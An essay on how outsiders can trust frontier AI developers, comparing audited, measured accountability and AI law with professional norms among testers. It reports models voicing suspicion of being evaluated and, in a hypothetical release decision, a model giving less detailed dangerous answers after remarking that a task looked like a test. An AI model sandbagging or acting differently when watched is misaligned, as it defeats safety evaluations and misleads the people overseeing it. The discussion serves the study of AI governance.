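# Trust in regulated AI developers: measured accountability and shared professional norms

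## What it means to trust an AI developer

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing each new model, the company tests it for dangerous abilities and decides who may use it and under what restrictions. Most of the people who would suffer from a wrong decision have no part in it and cannot repeat the tests, so they have to take somebody else's word. In the United States, many are reluctant to. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), a paper in favour of independent certification, cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 59% of the public and 55% of AI experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

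Regulation does not solve the problem, since a regulator must also decide what to believe about work inside the company. A developer can give outsiders broadly two kinds of reason to rely on it. One is measured accountability, which requires the company to report its conduct against set indicators to outsiders who can judge it and impose consequences. The other is professional norms, the standards of conduct that members of an occupation expect of one another, whoever employs them, and would keep even if nobody were watching. How much outsiders should rely on either depends on what trust is and what would justify it.

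### Trust and trustworthiness

To trust someone is to rely on them to do what one cannot fully check or enforce. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control it. On this definition, an employee can cooperate with a colleague without trusting him if she runs no risk, for example because a powerful manager would punish him for harming her. Predictability is not enough for trust either. When a boss always punishes people who bring him bad news, employees can predict his reaction, and for that reason they become unwilling to take the risk of telling him.

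Penalties could make a developer's conduct dependable without anyone trusting the developer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* says that past some threshold, the more we monitor and constrain people, the less we trust them. Many philosophers add that trust, unlike mere reliance, can be betrayed; an alarm clock that fails to ring only disappoints its owner. If a company was careful, a citizen who wants no epidemic may not need to care whether it acted out of conscience or fear of a fine. But fear of a fine restrains a company only where someone could detect the offence, and much of what matters in testing a model happens where nobody outside the company could.

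Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the party being trusted. A party is trustworthy if it is competent, honest and reliable in the matter for which others rely on it. People can trust a party that is not trustworthy. Both trust and trustworthiness also apply to particular tasks. Someone might reasonably trust a developer to keep payment details secure but not to judge whether its model could help a poisoner.

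In the 2009 lecture *Trust, Trustworthiness and Audit*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that trust is valuable to those who place it only if they place it well. Investors, including professionals thought to be shrewd, entrusted billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, while some parents refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and exposed their children to measles. A campaign to raise trust in general would have helped the parents, who trusted too little, but not the investors, who trusted too much. As O'Neill put it in a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life". The proper aim is to trust the trustworthy and refuse the rest. The Pew figures therefore settle very little, because they don't show whether the 59% are too suspicious or the remainder too credulous.

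In the Reith Lectures excerpted as *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), O'Neill also observed that people give up nothing by telling pollsters they distrust an industry, and often go on buying from it. Their behavior is better evidence than their answers when they could easily go elsewhere, but it is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust when they cannot opt out. Both situations arise with AI. A person can decline to use a chatbot, but cannot avoid the consequences if a stranger uses one to make a weapon. The popularity of a developer's products is therefore poor evidence of whether people trust it with risks they cannot avoid.

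Judging trustworthiness is harder than surveying attitudes. O'Neill thought the difficulty was fundamental, because the untrustworthy have to hide that they are untrustworthy. In daily life we rely on repeated dealings with people we know. With large institutions we need indirect evidence of honesty, competence, reliability and motivation, and the sources she lists include professional codes, qualifications, performance targets, regulatory supervision and audit. Such arrangements can give an organisation a reason to behave well and help outsiders decide whether to believe it. O'Neill thought many existing ones did the second badly. For example, a consent form that a patient cannot follow protects the doctor from liability but gives the patient no better grounds for confidence. Her remedy was to make accountability more intelligent, not to abandon it. No arrangement removes the need for trust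 altogether, since someone must still rely on the auditors who check the accounts.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

The indirect evidence would have to show ability, benevolence and integrity. Mayer and colleagues drew these three qualities from earlier research, some of which listed as many as ten that lead people to trust. Ability is the set of skills and competences that gives a party influence in a particular domain. Benevolence is the extent to which the party seems to want to do good to the person trusting it, apart from any profit in doing so. Integrity is the perception that the party keeps to principles which that person finds acceptable. Whether the principles are acceptable matters for companies, because people who reject the pursuit of profit at all costs would not credit a firm with integrity for pursuing it consistently.

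Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently. Mayer and colleagues imagined a junior employee looking for a mentor. A senior colleague might be expert and principled but have no attachment to the junior, who would then hesitate to admit a mistake. A kind colleague who did not understand the company could harm the junior's career. Similarly, one AI developer might employ excellent testers but conceal their findings, while another might have good intentions but do poor testing.

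For the public, benevolence is the weakest of these grounds for trust. It requires the developer to have some attachment to the person trusting it, and people gather evidence of benevolence as they get to know the developer. Mayer and colleagues expected integrity to matter most early in a relationship, before people have that evidence. Most people never get past that stage with an AI company, so they have to rely on ability and integrity.

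The model also has to be extended here, because it describes one person's trust in another at work. *Foundations of Organizational Trust* tested a broader set of qualities on whole organisations, using survey data from 1,298 people in four stakeholder groups. It split ability into managerial and technical competence, and added transparency and identification. Which qualities mattered varied systematically with the depth of the relationship and whether the person was inside or outside the organisation. According to *Unconventional Insights for Managing Stakeholder Trust*, an article for managers on the same theme in MIT Sloan Management Review, customers weighted technical competence heavily. The groups in that article were customers, suppliers, employees and investors, so the results do not transfer directly to regulators or to people who have no dealings with the company.

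### Calculation and shared identity

People can also differ in why they expect another party to keep its word. The psychologists Lewicki and Bunker, in *Developing and Maintaining Trust in Work Relationships* (1996), treated trust as confident positive expectations about another's motives in a risky situation, and distinguished types of trust by the source of that confidence. Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie described these types in *Models of Interpersonal Trust* (2006). Calculus-based trust rests on judging that the other party would gain by keeping its word and lose by breaking it, especially in reputation. Identification-based trust rests on desires and values shared so fully that one party can act for the other. Lewicki and Bunker placed knowledge-based trust between these two types. It comes from knowing someone well enough to predict what they will do.

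They saw the types as stages. Every working relationship begins with trust based on calculation, many progress to trust based on knowledge, and a few reach identification. Some relationships never need to leave the first stage. A client trusts a stockbroker partly because securities law narrowly limits what the broker may do, and nobody expects them to develop a shared view of life. Trust in a regulated AI developer might also stay at the first stage.

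The evidence for the scheme is mixed. In one early survey the three types were distinct, with respondents scoring highest on identification for the person they trusted most and highest on calculation for professional contacts. In later studies the scale for calculated trust was not reliable across different relationships, and the researchers dropped it. Lewicki has also revised the theory. In a 2017 interview with Nicole Gillespie, *Trust dynamics and repair*, he said that he and Bunker had largely abandoned knowledge-based trust because knowing someone is a cause of trust, not a form of it. He also rejected the idea of a scale running from calculation to identity. Both can be present at once, and a shared professional background may lead someone to place some trust in a stranger before they have had any dealings. Calculation and identity are better understood as reasons for trusting, which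 people combine, than as a classification of relationships.

Measured accountability relies mainly on calculation. The argument is that the developer will behave well because outsiders will notice and penalize misconduct. Professional norms rely mainly on identity. A researcher who thinks of herself as a member of a profession loses self-respect, and standing among her peers, if she fudges a result. The two overlap, since she can also calculate the effect on her standing. Other researchers may trust her as one of their own, but members of the public do not share that identity. They first need some reason to believe that the profession has these standards and that its members act on them.

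### What happens before a release

When a model is ready or nearly ready, the developer's staff test it in the areas where they fear misuse or loss of control. They compare the results with thresholds in the company's published safety framework, which states which risks the company tests for and what it will do at each level. Then they choose safeguards, and the company publishes a summary.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is such a summary. The two names refer to one model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it. Anthropic judged that the model had reached its first threshold for chemical and biological danger, CB-1, at which a model can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical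 background make a known weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of the second threshold, CB-2, at which a model could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

Anthropic's evaluation of the model's successor, Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, illustrates some of how staff reach such a view. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, quoted the company's account in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants used the model on two scientific scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and graders marked their reports. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario,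 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept overrating the novelty of small changes to existing work. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that the company had not said clearly what higher number would have changed its conclusion.

An outsider could not check that conclusion using the version on general sale, because Fable 5.2's safeguards block most biology research tasks and pass the request to a different model (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and the evaluation group METR did test the underlying model before release, but outside testers depend on the access a developer gives them. Mowshowitz noted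 that METR had an early version of the model, not the released one, when it estimated how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that they were under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model did. By Anthropic's own account, this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict, and the difficulty would remain for outside testers even if they had full access.

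A developer also has a stake in its own safety judgments. In Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the June launch announcement, the company said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively, accepting that they would catch some harmless requests, to release the model "both safely and quickly". By August it had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. That may well have been right, since blocking legitimate biologists also does harm. But users notice when a safeguard refuses harmless requests, and hardly anyone outside the company can notice when it lets dangerous ones through. This is why, as *Closing the AI Trust Gap* says, companies that invest heavily in safety cannot reliably set their products apart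 from those of companies that merely claim to.

How much of this a person sees depends on their relationship to the developer. A colleague of the testers may have watched the failed runs and heard who argued for delay, but is also paid by the company. A regulator sees what the law requires the developer to disclose and whatever an audit finds. Business customers learn how well the model does their own work, but that is almost no evidence of how the company handles danger. The public has the published summary, news coverage and the company's reputation.

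### A release decision

Suppose a company has finished training a model and must decide whether it gives dangerous help with biology. A rival released a similar model last month. The testing team asked volunteers with basic technical training to plan a hazardous laboratory procedure, half of them with the model's help and half without, and graders marked the plans out of 100. Under the company's safety framework, a model that raises the average mark by 20 points or more cannot be generally released until engineers have built new safeguards, which would take three months. This model raised it by 17 points. But two testers who read the transcripts think the true figure is above 20, because in several sessions the model's output included a remark that the task looked like a test, and the answers after that were less detailed.

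In one version of the story, an outside auditor confirms that the team ran the test as the framework describes and that the score of 17 is correct. Because the score is below the limit of 20, the company releases the model. The two testers' doubts don't affect the decision unless the procedure includes a check for them. Anyone who relies on this arrangement has to believe that the test measures the real danger, that 20 is the right limit, and that the auditor is competent and independent. In return, they can hold the company to its rule. If the score had been 23, the company could not have released the model without visibly breaking that rule.

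In the other version, the score is only advice, and the model is released only if the testing team signs a statement that, in their professional judgement, it is safe. The two doubters can refuse to sign, which delays the release until the team has run a better test. Anyone who relies on this arrangement is relying on the ability and integrity of a few strangers whose employer wants them to sign. If the score were 23 and the team signed anyway, telling themselves that the test had always been crude and that the rival's model was already out, the public would have no way of knowing that the signed statement was unreliable.

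## Measured accountability and how AI law uses it

In the first version of the release decision, the company could have adjusted the limit, the test or the score to suit itself if no outsider had been checking. The constraint on the company therefore depended on its relationship with an outsider.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration, wrote about the European Union, which critics said suffered from accountability deficits. He complained that people used the word "accountability" for almost any kind of good government. He defined it more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or an agency, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

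This rules out several things that are often called accountability, including transparency and consultation. Transparency can give a forum the information it needs, but a company that posts a safety report on its website has not yet explained itself to any particular forum, and no particular person or body has to read the report. Consultation takes place before a decision, whereas an actor gives its account afterwards. Accountability can still prevent harm, because actors often anticipate a forum's criticism and change their plans. The obligation to give an account can be informal or even self-imposed, and Bovens gave voluntary audits as an example. But the actor must feel obliged to come forward, and cannot be free to give whatever account it likes.

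Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of punishment. Bovens thought it required the possibility of some kind of consequ
ences, because otherwise the actor is merely passing on information. He avoided the word "sanctions" because an ombudsman who cannot fine anyone may still get a wrong put right, and because bad publicity can wreck a career, as it did for the European commissioner Edith Cresson. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. An audit office can expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. An outside evaluator of AI models could do similar work without any powers of its own if a regulator was ready to act on its findings.

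### The steps of a measured regime

Measured accountability gives the forum something more definite to ask about. A minister who defends a policy in parliament is accountable without any numbers, but measured accountability needs a standard that defines what is acceptable and an indicator that turns the standard into something people can count or test. The actor reports its results, someone independent verifies the report, and failure to meet the standard has consequences. In the release decision, the standard was that a model must not give novices much dangerous help, and the indicator was the rise in their marks. The auditor verified the report, and the consequence of too high a score was a delay.

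If one step is missing, the others lose most of their value. Without a standard, a company can report that its model raised marks by 17 points, and nobody can say whether that is too many. Mowshowitz made this kind of complaint about Mythos 5.2. With a standard but no indicator, a company can promise to keep risk "acceptable" and always maintain that it has. If it has both but doesn't have to report, outsiders learn of a failure only from a leak or an accident. A report that nobody verifies is only as reliable as its writers are honest, and their honesty is what outsiders were trying to judge. If a bad result has no consequences, a company under commercial pressure can publish it, express regret and release the model anyway.

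A regime can have all of these steps and still fall short of Bovens's definition if it gives the forum no chance to ask questions. A regulator who received only the score of 17 would not learn about the sessions in which the model remarked that the task looked like a test, but might well find out if allowed to ask the testers whether anything about the results had worried them.

### Measurement without power

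Measuring an organisation is different from stakeholder control, which is the power that regulators, investors, customers, the public and others with an interest in the organisation have over it. A company can publish numbers that none of them has the power to act on. But investors may be able to replace a company's directors without knowing anything about its biology tests. As Bovens pointed out, a government can control an organisation through orders, laws or financial incentives without asking it to explain itself.

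Published numbers sometimes have an effect even when few people act on them. In the Netherlands and the UK, inspectors put their reports on individual schools online. Bovens saw little evidence that many parents moved their children or complained in response, yet head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. Presumably they knew that parents, journalists and local councils could compare their schools with others nearby. But a dissatisfied parent can at least look for another school, an option that people harmed by a misused AI model would not have.

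More stakeholder control does not necessarily mean more safety. Different forums judge by different criteria, which Bovens called the problem of many eyes. An investor might press a developer to release a model that a regulator would prefer it to hold back.

Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argued that the public needs experts with authority to act for it. Most people are subject to AI without choosing it, and often without noticing, so they cannot assess each system or punish a bad one by refusing to use it. They can, however, trust or distrust the whole arrangement of rules and enforcement around AI. Knowles and Richards thought that people need to know that competent auditors can examine AI systems, and to see harmful ones withdrawn. In their view, companies' own documents and ethics boards are useful but cannot provide enough assurance. Explaining to the public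 how AI works might even reduce trust, because it implies that people have to judge the systems for themselves.

This argument comes from sociological theory and is more about what would lead people to trust AI than about when they should. A visible system of audits could reassure the public even if the auditors were useless, and that trust would fail O'Neill's test of being well placed. Whether trust is well placed therefore depends largely on whether auditors tell the truth and whether truthful audits lead anyone to behave better.

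### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on both points comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants likely to pollute heavily must submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's pollution control board. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run there with the board.

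Before the experiment, the system had nearly every step of a measured regime. The law set limits for each pollutant, auditors were supposed to take readings at each plant three times a year, and the board received their reports. The board could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, and in the previous year it had disconnected about one in ten of the plants in the study. There were also rules to keep auditors honest. They needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for filing false reports.

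The weakness was that plants chose and paid their own auditors. They reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, though a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. The low price suggests that many auditors were not taking all the readings. Auditors known for leniency could also expect more business.

The researchers randomly chose about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to follow different rules. They assigned each of these plants a random auditor, who was paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to these checks.

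Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. For suspended particulates, an air pollutant, auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit and 73% were in a narrow band just below it. In the repeat readings, 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings were false reports of compliance. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Recruiting better audit firms does not seem to explain the improvement, because firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution at plants that had neither chosen nor paid them.

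About six months after the last audits, the plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). That gap is partly due to a few very dirty plants under the old rules. It shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped, though the researchers gave reasons to think those readings were genuine. The improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily have been chance.

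Duflo and colleagues attributed this pattern to how the board punished offenders. When the board acted against plants with readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off their utilities in under 10% of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70% of cases. Better verification therefore led the plants most at risk of serious consequences to clean up, but apparently did little to change the conduct of the others.

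The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the money helped. The researchers warned that over a longer period the checkers might begin to collude with the auditors. The result is also difficult to apply to AI, because people who test AI models for danger have no method as well established as the one used in Gujarat, where a second technician could take the same reading at the same boiler stack, usually within a couple of weeks. An AI developer may also be able to improve a score without reducing the danger.

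### What developers must report

As of December 2026, AI law requires extensive reporting but much less verification. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, covers developers that have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. It places stricter duties on large developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Kodama and Chen (2026) explained the duties for laboratory staff in *Frontier AI safety regulations*. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Normally every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models.

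All developers under SB 53 must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. These include a death or injury from loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke deception. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

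A large developer that breaks its own framework or fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. Several violations would add up, but the bad publicity might well do more harm than the fine. Because the penalty falls on the company as a whole, it avoids what Bovens called the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who was responsible. The drawback is that a tester who approved a dubious result does not have to answer for it personally, unlike a doctor, who would face a disciplinary tribunal.

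The European Union's AI Act imposes safety requirements on companies that have used at least 10²⁵ operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office gives them a waiver. A company can meet these requirements by following the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, whose safety chapter OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines, as Meta did, must still show the European Commission that it complies in some other way, and can expect more requests for information.

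Signatories send the AI Office their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to it. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They must follow up by analyzing the root cause and describing what they have done or recommend doing about it.

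Signatories to the Code also undertake to have qualified independent evaluators test each new frontier model, unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer", and to give them adequate time, information and access. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days before release. They may also receive a version of the model with minimal safeguards, so they can avoid the obstacle that safeguards pose to anyone testing a version on general sale, such as Fable 5.2. The developer still appoints the evaluators. The Commission was due to begin enforcement in August 2026, a year after signatories were first supposed to comply.

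New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident and requires more detailed frameworks. By Kodama and Chen's account, only the EU Code calls for outside evaluators. SB 53 relies on state officials to read what developers send them and on whistleblowers, whom it protects, to expose what developers leave out.

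### What the safety frameworks promise

Because SB 53 penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, its strictness depends partly on what the companies chose to write. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks of the 12 companies that had kept a promise, made at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, to publish one. Its 65 weighted criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who oversees the process. Two researchers split the initial scoring, marking each framework from 0% to 100% on every criterion, and two more reviewed the results. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

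Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the typical company could triple its score by copying its peers. It would still fall well short of the benchmark, which the researchers called aspirational and which draws on industries with decades more practice.

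These scores are for documents, and a company might be more or less careful than its framework suggests. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. Some of the scoring required judgement, and the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its framework. In February 2026 the company replaced that version with one that dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and published a long explanation of why.

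The frameworks would be hard to enforce, and their wording shows why more clearly than their total scores do. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Google DeepMind tracks the danger that a model could speed up AI research itself. An earlier version of its framework described this as a substantial acceleration from 2020–2024 rates and gave a doubling as an example, but the later version refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". A regulator could try to show that the rate of progress had doubled, but would have much more trouble proving that it had accelerated substantially. The later version also lets the company justify releasing a model because it adds little to the risk from competitors' models. If several companies reason this way, each can lower its standards because the others have. xAI committed to having outsiders test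 its safeguards in its February 2025 framework, but dropped that commitment from the August version.

Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks are better at helping companies learn than at letting outsiders hold them to account. They acknowledged that flexibility may be sensible while nobody knows which precautions will work. But a law that fines companies for breaking their commitments needs those commitments to be specific enough to identify a breach, and the researchers noted that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation under SB 53.

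### Auditors whom nobody has to hire

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws that regulate auditors of AI but do not require any developer to hire one. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, AB 1405, said that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework". CBS News quoted her in a report misleadingly headlined *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

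According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, AB 1405 allows only auditors on a state register to audit the controls that a company needs to comply with California law on AI, starting on 1 January 2029. These auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work, or take a client if they have a financial or other interest likely to impair their objectivity. Each audit report must describe the limits of the audit and whether the client kept to its internal safety standards. The state's Government Operations Agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

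The other law, SB 813, creates a higher tier of auditors, called independent verification organisations, which must satisfy the agency that they have the expertise and methods to assess AI risks. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes this framework as voluntary, but developers do have some reason to use it. If someone sues a company over harm from an AI model, the fact that the company had an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The practical effect is unclear, but a court might treat the audit as a point in the company's favour.

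Gujarat's experience gives reason to doubt that this will be enough. Gujarat also certified its auditors, restricted whom they could audit and threatened to strike off the dishonest ones, yet auditors still reported many dirty plants as clean. AB 1405's bar on financial interests presumably does not cover the audit fee, since otherwise no developer could pay for an audit. Auditors must show their registration numbers in their advertisements, which implies that developers will shop around for an auditor. The summary includes nothing like Gujarat's random assignment, central pool of fees or repeat readings.

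If audits are voluntary, a developer that expects a bad report can also decide not to commission one. Even in Gujarat, where a plant could lose its water and electricity for failing to submit an audit, about three in ten plants in the study did not submit one in a given year. Some had closed or were exempt, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that under the old rules the dirtiest plants were especially likely not to submit one.

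Newsom has shown some interest in going further. Executive Order N-9-26, which he signed nine days after the two laws, brought some of their deadlines forward by about a year. According to Mondaq, the agency must publish the criteria for independent verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and open the register of auditors by a later deadline that year. The order also called for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on several stronger measures, including having the verification organisations check frontier developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, possibly from inside the laboratories. Such verification would add the step that SB 53 lacks, especially if the state, rather than the developer, chose the verifier and set the fee.

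## Professional norms as a source of trust

Even an auditor chosen by the state would mostly check tests that the developer's own staff had designed, run and written up. Staff who wanted a low score could pick an easy test, or stop looking once they had the answer they wanted, and an auditor who checked every number might find nothing wrong. Outsiders could still believe the result if they had good reason to think that people in that line of work would be ashamed to do this, as members of many occupations say they would be, though this is true of only some of them.

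### What makes an occupation a profession

*Professionalism: The Third Logic* (2001), by the sociologist Eliot Freidson, sets out the features of a profession and compares three ways of controlling work. In a market, customers decide who gets the work and whether it is good enough; in a bureaucracy, managers do; and under professionalism, the members of the occupation do. Freidson described a pure form of professionalism that real occupations only approach.

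In that pure form, the work rests on a specialised body of theory and requires too much judgement to be reduced to rules. Members train for a long time outside the workplace, usually at a university, under teachers who belong to the occupation. They need a credential to practise, and the occupation controls who gets one. Because outsiders lack the knowledge to judge the work, members judge and discipline one another. They also profess to put good work before money, and to serve some value, such as health or justice, that can override the wishes of an employer or client.

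A professional credential gives outsiders evidence of ability. Because the profession controls who may practise, its discipline also has some force. A doctor who loses her licence cannot practise at another hospital, whereas an employee fired by one company can join a rival. But the duty to people other than the employer matters most to the public, because without it members could meet all their professional standards and still serve only whoever pays them.

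Freidson knew that professions also use these powers to protect themselves. Restricting entry raises members' incomes, and peers who recognise bad work do not always act on it. In *Doctoring Together* (1975), his study of a medical group practice, doctors were reluctant to confront a colleague whose work they thought poor, and tended to just stop sending him patients. That protected the patients they would have referred, but the colleague's other patients did not know about the doctors' concerns.

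### How norms could work without measurement

Outsiders need professional norms mainly when they cannot easily tell good work from bad. In *Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans* (1980), the management scholar William Ouchi argued that the best way to organise work depends on how hard it is to judge each person's contribution and how far people's aims conflict. Where contributions are easy to judge, people can trade in a market even if their aims conflict. The 10,000 workers in a steel mill could in theory trade with one another too, but nobody can tell how much each has added to the finished steel, so a company employs them all and supervisors watch them. Supervisors need standards to judge what they see, and standards are of little help when every task is unusual or everyone's work depends on everyone else's.

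Ouchi called the remaining arrangement a clan. Its members have learned to want the same thing, so nobody has to measure what each contributes. His main example was the Japanese company that hired inexperienced people, taught them to accept its goals as their own, and based their pay on factors such as length of service and number of dependants. The company didn't need to measure their performance because they were already inclined to do what was best for it.

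Testing a new AI model for danger seems suited to a clan. Each model differs from the last, and when testers report that they found no dangerous ability, it can be hard to tell whether the model has none or they did not try hard enough to find it. But a clan suits such work only if its members' aims agree, and Ouchi's scheme includes no good arrangement for work that is very hard to judge when aims conflict. It also matters whose aims agree. The Japanese company could rely on its staff because they shared its aims, but that would not reassure people living next to one of its factories.

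The economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton tried to explain why someone would act on a shared standard when nobody could tell whether she had. In *Identity and the Economics of Organizations* (2005), they assumed that a worker's well-being depends partly on whether she lives up to the ideal for the kind of person she takes herself to be. In simple form:

U = ln y − e + I − t × |E − e|

Here U is her utility, y is her income and e is her effort. I is the satisfaction she gets from belonging to a category, such as officer or member of the firm. E is the effort an ideal member of that category would make, and t is how much it hurts her to depart from it.

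Suppose a careful safety test takes 10 more units of effort than a perfunctory one. A tester with no ideal about how to test needs a reward worth 10 units of utility to do the careful test. If she thinks of herself as someone who tests carefully, and t is 0.7, the perfunctory test saves her 10 units of effort but she loses 7 in self-respect, so a reward worth 3 is enough. If t is greater than 1, she does the careful test even if nobody will ever know. But a tester whose ideal is to do as little as possible would, with a t of 0.7, need a reward worth 17.

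Akerlof and Kranton therefore expected organisations to rely on identity where effort is hard to observe or reward. Their leading example was West Point, the American military academy, which trains officers whom no one can supervise closely in battle. It spends four years turning cadets into people who would feel bad about themselves if they failed as officers. The model only illustrates the idea, and Akerlof and Kranton acknowledged that the mathematics would be the same if some workers simply found effort less of a burden than others.

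The formula does not specify the ideal. In the article, a worker who identifies with the firm has the ideal of acting in its interest, so a tester with that identity might feel ashamed of delaying a profitable release. In *Identity, Supervision, and Work Groups* (2008), Akerlof and Kranton let workers identify instead with their work group, which has its own ideal. The public would benefit if testers identified with an occupation whose ideal is to test carefully even when the employer will dislike the result.

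A person may also feel worse when her colleagues fall short of the ideal, and can sometimes relieve the feeling by retaliating against them. This gives members of an occupation a motive to enforce its norms on one another, and often only they are able to do so. In the release decision, the two testers who read the transcripts noticed that the model's answers became less detailed after it remarked on the test. An official could have read the same transcripts without seeing anything odd. The testers could notice the change without a metric because they knew from experience what a full answer looks like. But they needed access to the transcripts, and many of the people best able to judge a company's tests work for its rivals, which seldom have that access.

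### Loyalty, conscience and safety culture

Company loyalty, which held Ouchi's Japanese firms together, can make staff careful without any professional norms. But it protects the public only while the company's interests and the public's coincide, and a release decision matters most when they don't. Professional norms apply across employers. In an earlier article, according to the Management And Accounting Web, Ouchi treated people who share a specialisation as a profession, whichever organisation they belong to. He did not expect professional and company ties to conflict, though. He thought that making a career inside a bureaucracy made professionals more attached to their employer. That attachment is good for the employer, but outsiders might prefer it to be somewhat weaker.

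A person's conscience may be stricter than any profession's code, but outsiders do not know what it requires, and colleagues who don't share it have no reason to back her up. At Volkswagen, engineers wrote software that reduced a diesel car's emissions only when it detected that inspectors were testing the car. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) recounts that some engineers objected to management but did not take their concerns to the authorities. They evidently thought the software was wrong, but they seem to have lacked a shared understanding that an engineer whose managers overrule her on such a matter must go over their heads, and that other engineers would think less of her if she didn't.

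Safety culture is the set of habits and priorities that shape how an organisation handles danger in daily work, such as whether managers thank people for bad news and give testers enough time. It belongs to the organisation, so an employee who leaves cannot take it with her as she can her professional standards, and a new chief executive can ruin it within a year. Safety culture and professional standards still support each other. For example, a norm that requires people to refuse to sign is much easier to follow in a company where refusing does not end a career.

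Managers can also use the language of professionalism for their own purposes. The sociologist Julia Evetts, in articles including *Professionalism: Value and Ideology* (2013), distinguished occupational from organisational professionalism. In occupational professionalism, practitioners set the standards, use their own discretion, and answer to colleagues and professional bodies, and employers and clients trust them to do so. In organisational professionalism, managers appeal to professionalism to control their staff, alongside hierarchy, standard procedures, targets and performance reviews. For example, a manager might tell an employee that a true professional would meet the deadline, which is useful because the employee may well believe it.

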